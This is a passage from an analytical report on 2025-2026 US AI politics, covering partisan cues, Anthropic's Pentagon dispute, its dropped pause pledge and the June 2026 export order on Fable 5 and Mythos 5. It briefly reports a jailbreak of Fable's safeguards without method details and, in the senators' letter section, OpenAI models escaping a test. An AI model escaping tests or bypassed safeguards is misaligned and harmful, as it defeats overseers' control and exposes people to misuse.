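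These arguments refute the claim that AI companies invented the danger. They are much weaker against Yandle's version of capture, in which sincere people support rules that also make them money. That version has to be judged law by law, and SB 53 provides little evidence for it.

### How a party cue changes minds

The October quarrel was brief, and most of it took place among technology executives, officials and the reporters who cover them. Coverage of the larger risk varied. Albergotti explained why Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself, and eWeek mentioned existential risk before turning to state laws and government contracts. Nolan wrote mainly about the companies, the officials and their positions on regulation, so a reader would have learned which side each billionaire was on but little about what Clark feared. Three articles are too few to describe the coverage as a whole,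 but they show how readers can pick up a party cue from a dispute without learning anything about the risk.

Few voters have time to study AI, so many follow politicians they trust, or do the opposite of what politicians they distrust recommend. Political scientists call a signal from the other side an out-group cue. The best evidence that these cues influence voters comes from climate change. Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic politicians unintentionally helped cause this.

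To test the idea, they first combined nearly 200 polls into two consistent measures of public scepticism about climate change, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one annual from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to analyse news coverage from the same years and measure several possible causes of scepticism, including what politicians from each party were telling the public. Finally, they compared the measures over time to see which messages rose and fell with scepticism.

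Cues from politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. This suggests that Republicans reacted against hearing Democrats champion the issue, as well as following their own leaders. But the association doesn't prove that the cues changed opinions. A Democratic climate bill, for example, could lead to both more speeches by Democrats and an advertising campaign by oil companies, and the advertisements might have changed people's minds. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, recruited through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Such participants don't represent the whole country, but the experiment provided further evidence that the cues themselves changed opinions.

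Tesler (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*. American conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution. Political messages seem to influence people most on subjects where they have not already formed beliefs from other sources. Few people learned a view of superintelligence from their parents or their church, so public opinion about it is probably more like opinion about climate change than about evolution.

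If AI follows the same pattern, Newsom's support for AI safety could put off more Republicans than Sacks's criticism does. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office blamed "the failure of the federal government" to pass a sensible AI policy. The investor Reid Hoffman was another unhelpful ally. He defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", and Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Krishnan had already told his followers that the AI safety lobby was traditionally allied with the left. Amodei tried to send the opposite cue by praising Vance, but his praise probably reached far fewer people than a statement by Vance himself would have.

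### What polls and campaign money show

The 2026 Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known American brands, shows a growing party gap. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and several other companies also widened. Forty-four percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Forty percent of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

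The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic was only 1 point, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year. The administration's attacks may have had little effect, or they may have offset a Republican preference for Anthropic, since Republicans rated most AI companies more favourably than Democrats did. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th, so it is unlikely that large numbers of Republicans had turned against Anthropic. Confirming this would require an earlier score for the company from each party.

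Scores like these measure trust in companies and hopes about jobs. A limited search found no survey that reports concern about human extinction by party in more than one year. The figures for careers are a poor substitute, because people in either party may expect to lose their jobs to AI but consider extinction absurd, or like ChatGPT but fear later AI systems.

The two main political networks focused on AI spent across party lines in the 2026 elections. Both used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which had raised more than $50 million for candidates it calls "pro-AI", spent $747,550 through its conservative affiliate on Chris Gober, a Texas candidate endorsed by Trump. It also criticised Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had led work on a state AI transparency bill. The rival network, Public First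 Action, had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. It backed two Republicans and a Democrat in Texas, and spent $1.62 million on the Democrat Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Transformer, which described these contests in March 2026, noted that two of the Texans had hardly any public record on AI. Both networks evidently thought they could win allies in either party. But donors who want influence in Congress would try this even if voters were dividing by party over AI, so the spending is better evidence about politicians than about the public.

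The disputes over state laws had therefore divided officials over regulation more clearly than they had divided voters over the risk. The division among officials was partly about which level of government should write the rules, since Anthropic and the White House both said they wanted a federal policy. It was also recent, as Democrats had been on both sides of SB 1047 in 2024, and a year later several Republicans in California's senate had voted for an early version of SB 53. The partisan gap over OpenAI is larger and better documented, but Trump's support for the industry and Democrats' worries about jobs explain it at least as well as disputes over safety do. Sacks did dismiss the risk itself and could have influenced voters' views on extinction, but he was an adviser whom many of them had probably never heard of.

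## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

On February 27, 2026, four months after David Sacks attacked Anthropic in the quarrel over state AI laws, President Donald Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. This dispute was over a military contract. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision.

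### From a contract to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force. The limits existed only as contract terms, because Anthropic could not see or technically block what the military asked Claude to do.

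In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

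Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, but AI could assemble them into a file on every citizen. His objection on weapons was practical, saying that Claude was not reliable enough to fight by itself when a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

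When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only against foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the department needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use. On February 26 Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

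Trump posted his order more than an hour before the deadline and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Soon after, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that works with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal designation of March 3 was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from national security systems. Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

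OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, OpenAI later amended the agreement and said the new wording prohibited domestic surveillance, but sceptics thought the wording was too vague to do so.

### What each side feared

Michael explained the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. Commanders who depend on an AI model in a war need to know that it will keep working, but outsiders cannot fully inspect Claude, and Anthropic trains every new version. Michael feared hidden biases, or changes that could make Claude fail during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time to ask for an exception to either limit.

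An Anthropic executive further increased his distrust by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that this was the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon's supporters added an argument about democracy. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, pointed out that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he thought that should be elected leaders, not company executives. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot plan with confidence around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

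Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Each new version replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation the executive had asked about. The government eventually conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

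The Pentagon had sound reasons to prefer a supplier that set no conditions. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who sided with Anthropic, accepted that those reasons could justify ending the contract. They do not justify Hegseth's wider ban, which would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin ruled for the company in California on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She noted that officials were discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while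 calling the company untrustworthy. Just over a week later, the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported Michael's view that the designation still stood.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform necessary work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, but the majority reasoned that the military would eventually need a newer one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that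 openly enforces the limits in its contract.

The majority had "no quarrel" with how Lin had read the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against criticism, while the majority thought it was reacting to a refusal to sign. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. The Apple case was in the news for six weeks, while this one has lasted since the winter and may continue for years.

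### Who joined in

Senators reacted before the deadline expired. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* quotes five of them, four of whom criticised the Pentagon or said Congress should set the rules. The Republican Thom Tillis asked, "Why in the hell are we having this discussion in public?" He added that Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could lead to mass surveillance. The Democrats Gary Peters and Mark Kelly also objected to surveillance, and Peters mentioned lethal force without human involvement. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, expected the two sides to settle and said the Pentagon had other suppliers.

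The fifth senator, Democrat Elissa Slotkin, blamed Congress for not setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. She and another Democrat, Adam Schiff, later proposed bills. The bills are stronger evidence of attention than remarks to a reporter, but they addressed the subject of the dispute, which was how the government may use AI. They would not limit how capable an AI system a lab may build.

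The lawsuits drew in many more people and groups, as Schattschneider would have expected once the weaker side appealed to bystanders. Supporters had submitted a dozen briefs for Anthropic in Washington by March 17, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The signatories included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups and associations of technology companies. Few of these groups work mainly on the risk of losing control of AI.

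The general public was slower to notice the dispute. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25, the day after the ultimatum, for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Only 12 percent had heard a lot about the dispute, and more than half had heard little or nothing. Awareness probably rose after Trump's post two days later. Still, 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees.

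Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, after the designation. Forty-two percent thought a company should decide how the military uses its AI, 23 percent wanted a compromise, and 17 percent thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. Forty-seven percent sided with Anthropic in the dispute, and 31 percent sided with Hegseth.

The table shows how the parties answered four questions from the two polls.

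| Statement | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | Morning Consult | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
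| Sided with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed far more about the two sides in the dispute than about the principle. The last question named Hegseth, and Trump had told his supporters which side to take before it was asked. The polls also used different wording and sampled different groups, so the figures cannot show how much of the gap Trump caused.

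Republicans who backed Hegseth may not have wanted what he was asking for. In a February poll, 81 percent of Republicans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, the same share as Democrats. That position is close to one of Anthropic's two limits, yet in another poll two weeks later only 14 percent of Republicans sided with the company. The party cue seems to have influenced which side Republicans took more than what they believed about the technology. They could likewise reject Anthropic and still worry about superintelligence, but neither poll reported results on that subject.

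### How much of the argument concerned superintelligence

Very little of the argument was about superintelligence. Trump and Hegseth wrote about who commands the armed forces. The senators didn't mention superintelligence or loss of control in their remarks to Axios. Morning Consult asked people about six possible worries, including misinformation, online tracking and foreign armies, and more than half were very concerned about each. The worry closest to loss of control was that AI might make errors in a military crisis with no human to intervene.

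In one of the comments that Change Research published, a young man compared the "General AI race" to a nuclear arms race that nobody would win. The other comments were about the contract, the role of Congress or general unease about AI in the military.

Scott Alexander, who worries about superintelligence, strongly supported Anthropic in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, but he would not have chosen this issue as the one to risk everything over. He doubted that autonomous weapons would add much to the danger from an AI with access to every computer on the internet. The company's behaviour mattered more to him than the weapons. Anthropic had recently played down the risk of AI seeking power, and Alexander had wondered whether this was an excuse to save money on safety work. When he saw the company risk its business over human misuse of AI, he concluded that it was giving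 its honest opinion about power-seeking and might change its mind if the evidence changed. The dispute raised Anthropic's credibility, at least with a reader who already respected it.

The contract was connected to the larger risk through surveillance, because a government could misuse AI to hold power permanently. Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January essay. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes a warning by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. He wrote that the United States "will functionally cease to be a republic" if the executive can use future AI without restrictions. Anyone who followed this argument learned about a possible catastrophe, but one in which AI obeys the people who control it.

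At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is also a central reason researchers worry about losing control of AI, since nobody can yet tell from inspecting a model what it will do in every situation. But the judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude one supplier, even though it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

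### The promise to pause

In the same week Anthropic resisted Hegseth, it withdrew a promise that had much more to do with superintelligence than their dispute did. Its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, had committed the company to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. The new version drops that general commitment, though Anthropic says it will still honor it if it has a substantial lead over its competitors.

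Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they had not. He argued that if Anthropic alone stopped training frontier models, it would lose the credibility to talk about risks at all. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies, gave another reason, which was that the old commitment had pressured staff to understate a model's abilities in internal risk assessments, because an honest finding could have forced the company to stop.

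Suppose two equally advanced labs would both prefer that everyone paused. If only one pauses, the other soon builds the dangerous model anyway, and the lab that paused has given up its influence for little gain in safety. Each lab therefore has a reason to continue. A promise to pause only with a large lead avoids this problem, but it would rarely take effect while several labs are close together.

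Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that reasoning on its own terms but found the change unsettling. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate. The Center for AI Safety warned of a vicious cycle in which each company's weaker promise speeds up development and gives its rivals a reason to weaken theirs.

The two events make a useful test of crowding out, because they involved the same company in the same week. Hashim wrote that the policy change was "buried among the news" of the dispute. In the remarks Axios quoted, senators discussed Anthropic's limits on its own technology but didn't mention the dropped promise, a closely related subject. Neither poll reported a question about it.

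Specialists, however, covered both the dispute and the dropped promise. Hashim made the promise Transformer's lead story and covered the dispute further down and in a separate article. The Center for AI Safety discussed both in one newsletter, and PauseAI used the dispute to criticise the new policy. This counts against the idea that specialists in long-term risk are the most easily distracted, though three organisations are a small sample and all publish regularly on AI anyway.

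The dispute may have made some specialists less critical of Anthropic without making them less attentive to AI risk. One reader replied to Wiblin on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement has long funded work on AI risk. The reader had seen many effective altruists become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because its opponent was so obviously in the wrong. Someone who thinks the government is trying to destroy a company may hesitate to criticize that company's safety policy in the same week.

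Congress probably would not have reacted to the dropped promise even in a quieter week. Few members took superintelligence seriously to begin with, and a company's voluntary policy gives them nothing to vote on. The Pentagon dispute, by contrast, had a deadline, a threat and a possible violation of constitutional rights. It is more plausible that the dispute crowded out coverage in general newspapers, whose technology reporters had a more dramatic story about the same company, but Hashim's remark is an impression and not a count of articles. Researchers could test this better by comparing coverage of the dropped promise with coverage of an earlier change, if they can find one made when Anthropic was not in the headlines. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company had weakened its commitments several times before.

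### Three verdicts on the quarrel

The Economist argued that the quarrel made an AI disaster more likely. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Transformer, pointed out that the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic only because the company had done the work needed to handle classified material, and added that "everyone else is taking notes". If other labs respond by avoiding the government, officials will learn less about dangerous models before release, which could raise the risk of a disaster.

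Anthropic itself did not respond that way. Before it made Mythos available outside the company in April, it briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model, and on April 17 Amodei had talks at the White House about working together. So the dispute did not end cooperation even with the company the government was punishing. Its effect on other labs is harder to observe, because a lab that decides not to set a limit, or not to criticise the Pentagon, has no reason to announce that decision.

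Ball was more hopeful and thought the dispute had opened the first real public debate about who controls frontier AI. The briefs support his view because they came from judges, theologians and soldiers, who don't usually argue about AI policy. Californians had argued over SB 1047 in 2024, so this may not have been the first such debate, but the Pentagon dispute involved the president and raised a question anyone could understand, which was whether a company or the government should decide how to use AI. That question only makes sense if one of them is able to decide, and neither would be after a loss of control.

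Some of the Pentagon's supporters accused their opponents of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI "is now opposed to government control of AI". Wiblin, who had called for more government oversight of frontier AI for years, replied that this charge reduces many separate questions to a single scale, from less government to more. A person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. Similarly, someone can support safety rules for training frontier models and oppose punishing a company that will not help with mass surveillance.

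Wiblin also answered Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that no government would let a private company build something so powerful on its own terms. This was one of the few arguments for the Pentagon's side based on the prospect of very powerful AI. Wiblin largely agreed with it in the abstract but doubted that it explained Hegseth's actions. He argued that officials who believed it would have dealt with every leading lab, asked Congress for new powers and worried about China stealing the designs. The Pentagon instead punished one company and signed contracts with its rivals.

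Wiblin's reply refutes the charge of hypocrisy, but people who want regulation still face a practical problem. A government that can quickly stop a dangerous model can use the same power against a company it dislikes, and judges who defer to officials on national security may not be able to tell which of these it is doing. In June the government used such a power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying they were dangerous.

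## The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 relied on export law, which exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. The Dutch government had also used an export licence in the bird flu dispute.

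### From Mythos to the order

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and let only selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of them still had no fix. Anthropic had chosen this restriction itself, but by the end of the month the White House reportedly opposed its plan to give more organisations access.

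Congress reacted to the model well before the export order. In May, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration, CyberScoop reported. Thirty-five House members from both parties sent a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on May 13 (Rep. Latta's office, 2026). Most of their seven requests were about software flaws, including how agencies should sort and repair thousands of them at once.

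But the members also wrote that the lesson from Mythos was "not limited to cybersecurity". They warned that general-purpose models might become better at weapons research and AI research before agencies could adjust. They asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in ability, including the ability to develop successor models. The letter did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, though automated AI research is one of the main ways people expect both to come about. Three of the signatories, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Nathaniel Moran, had spoken at the House hearing of June 2025.

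Officials disagreed about how strict new rules should be, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump then postponed an executive order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409.

The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the section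 on frontier models states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. The export order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

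### Two accounts of June 12

Amazon contacted senior officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives two conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official told reporters that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., demanded that both models be offline within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. The export order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

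David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and a co-chair of a presidential science council, gave the fullest version of the government's case on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the problem, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He denied that the government's action was linked to its earlier disputes with the company.

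Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It argued that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

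The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and left Fable online, which officials could honestly have understood as a refusal. The security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She was an informed outsider, though Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. That suspicion would have given them stronger grounds for concern, but nobody has published evidence for it, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their conversations about Fable.

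Company and government staff then met online every day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, and Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 users regained access the next day. Bove called the result a "fragile truce".

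Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the settlement. Anthropic strengthened the safeguard in question and promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. Anthropic said government testers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

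### What people argued about

A small sample of sources shows roughly what the dispute was about. It consists of seven news reports, the two Anthropic statements, five commentaries, and a letter that five senators sent on August 3, which Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) published. Four of the news reports are by Nolan, Tom's Hardware and Axios, which published two, the second being *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The other three are Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) in the *Washington Post*, and Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a reposted Politico article.

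The commentaries are Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay from the Internet Governance Project (2026), and *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a column by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations.

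The table shows how many of the 15 texts discussed each subject. A text can count towards several rows. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| Subject | What people disagreed about | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking | How dangerous the model was, and whether others were just as dangerous | 15 |
| Due process | Whether the government had clear rules and a proper legal basis | 11 |
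| Foreign access | Whether China had obtained Mythos, and whether allies could rely on American AI | 8 |
| Personalities | Whether Anthropic's leaders were reckless, arrogant or hard to reach | 6 |
| Superintelligence, loss of control or misalignment | Whether AI might escape human control, and what to do about it | 6 |

The counts for the three middle rows depend on how much discussion is enough to qualify, so another reader might get slightly different numbers. The last row is clearer because none of the seven news reports, and neither of Anthropic's two statements, mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or misalignment. The closest remark came from the Republican senator Todd Young, who told Politico that the risk "could conceivably be catastrophic" but did not describe the catastrophe.

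The press gave personalities at least as much space as loss of control, and the stories about personalities were much easier to follow. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was absent because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company replied that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Kate Aronoff complained about this kind of coverage.

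All five commentaries mentioned the larger risk, but only the Center for AI Safety explained how it could arise. It described how AI systems that fully automate their own development might improve faster and faster until they became superintelligent, and why companies were racing to achieve this despite the risk of losing control. Just Security listed loss of control as one of four dangers. Ben Thompson of Stratechery wrote about superintelligence mainly because he feared the power it would give Anthropic. The Internet Governance Project mentioned the danger to reject it as the basis for policy, arguing that AI is one part of a global digital economy and not a special threat.

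Froman called Andrea Miotti's proposed treaty against superintelligence "rather draconian" and joked that Fable might write the first draft, but without the dispute, a column for foreign-policy readers might never have mentioned the treaty. Most of the commentary appeared in publications that follow AI policy, so the general press probably discussed superintelligence even less than the total suggests.

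### Two essays from the same weeks

Anthropic and Amodei published two essays on long-term AI risk just before the order. On June 4 the company released *When AI builds itself*, which described how Claude was doing a growing share of Anthropic's research. According to the Center for AI Safety, the essay described three possible futures: progress levels off, AI speeds up research under human supervision, or AI completely automates its own development. Anthropic acknowledged that the third carried a risk of losing control. It thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but said it would not pause alone.

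On June 10 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Just Security's summary, his main proposal was a law requiring qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. On June 12 the government restricted his company's models because of the danger of cyberattacks.

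None of the seven news reports mentioned either essay, although both essays concerned the same company and the second was days old. Two of the commentaries mentioned them. The Center for AI Safety gave the June 4 essay as much prominence as the order, and Just Security opened with Amodei's essay. Coverage of Anthropic's weaker promise to pause had followed the same pattern in February.

The order may have kept the essays out of the news, but newspapers might have ignored them anyway. Researchers could compare how many general newspapers described Amodei's essay in its first week with how many described the similar essays by the chief executives of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If far fewer covered Amodei's, the order probably drew coverage away from it.

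For readers who already followed AI policy, the order made Amodei's essay more relevant. He had argued that officials needed a law to deal with dangerous models, and the government had just dealt with one without such a law. The order also gave readers an obvious example of why he wanted models tested, but only for the danger from hacking, so a reader could agree with him about testing and still see no reason to test for loss of control.

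### Congress and the draft law

Politico's reporters spoke to roughly a dozen members of Congress in the week after the order. Members of both parties saw a chance to pass a law that would take back some authority from the executive branch. The Republican senator John Curtis said that everyone was realising "you need some type of government oversight", but that they were still struggling over what kind. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said he would support mandatory government reviews of models where national security was concerned.

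These remarks are evidence of attention, though a reporter looking for momentum would naturally quote the members who felt it. There were also obstacles. Ted Cruz, whose Senate committee handles AI policy, knew only what the press had reported. Some Democrats preferred to wait for the November midterms because they hoped to win the House and write a stricter law. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the chances of federal AI standards would be high "if it weren't for Donald Trump".

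On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what analysis his department had done before the order and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine requests. They asked about the legal basis for such orders, who made the decisions, and how a company could appeal, and they called for a framework set out in law.

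Most of the senators' letter was about process and competition with China. The senators warned that customers who feared another sudden shutdown might switch to Chinese models. That argument could help to pass clear rules, but it assumes that the goal is greater use of American AI, which gives anyone who accepts it a reason to oppose a slowdown. The senators did support action against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves", but they cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test, so this part of the letter is poor evidence of the June order's influence.

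The most important bill was already public when the dispute began. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan asked for comments on a draft national framework for AI (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had also signed the May letter to Cairncross, so he was already paying attention to frontier AI before the order. He later signed the June letter to Lutnick.

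The draft covers much more than hacking. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for assessing catastrophic risk and follow them, including when they use a model only internally. Licensed outside auditors would check whether each plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

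The draft is stronger than SB 53 in one way, since SB 53 requires no outside audits. But it would also impose a three-year ban on state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, which would probably suspend much of SB 53. People worried about loss of control would benefit overall if the federal auditors were competent and independent. If Congress weakened the audits during negotiations but kept the ban, they would have less protection than before.

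The House Democrats' AI commission criticised the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Politico noted that the draft did not require the government to review models before release, which might be harder to defend after the order. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part covering independent audits and transparency reports as a bill. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the draft the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at a comprehensive AI law. The dispute may have helped the bill by making Congress more interested in the subject, but the proposal did not come from the dispute.

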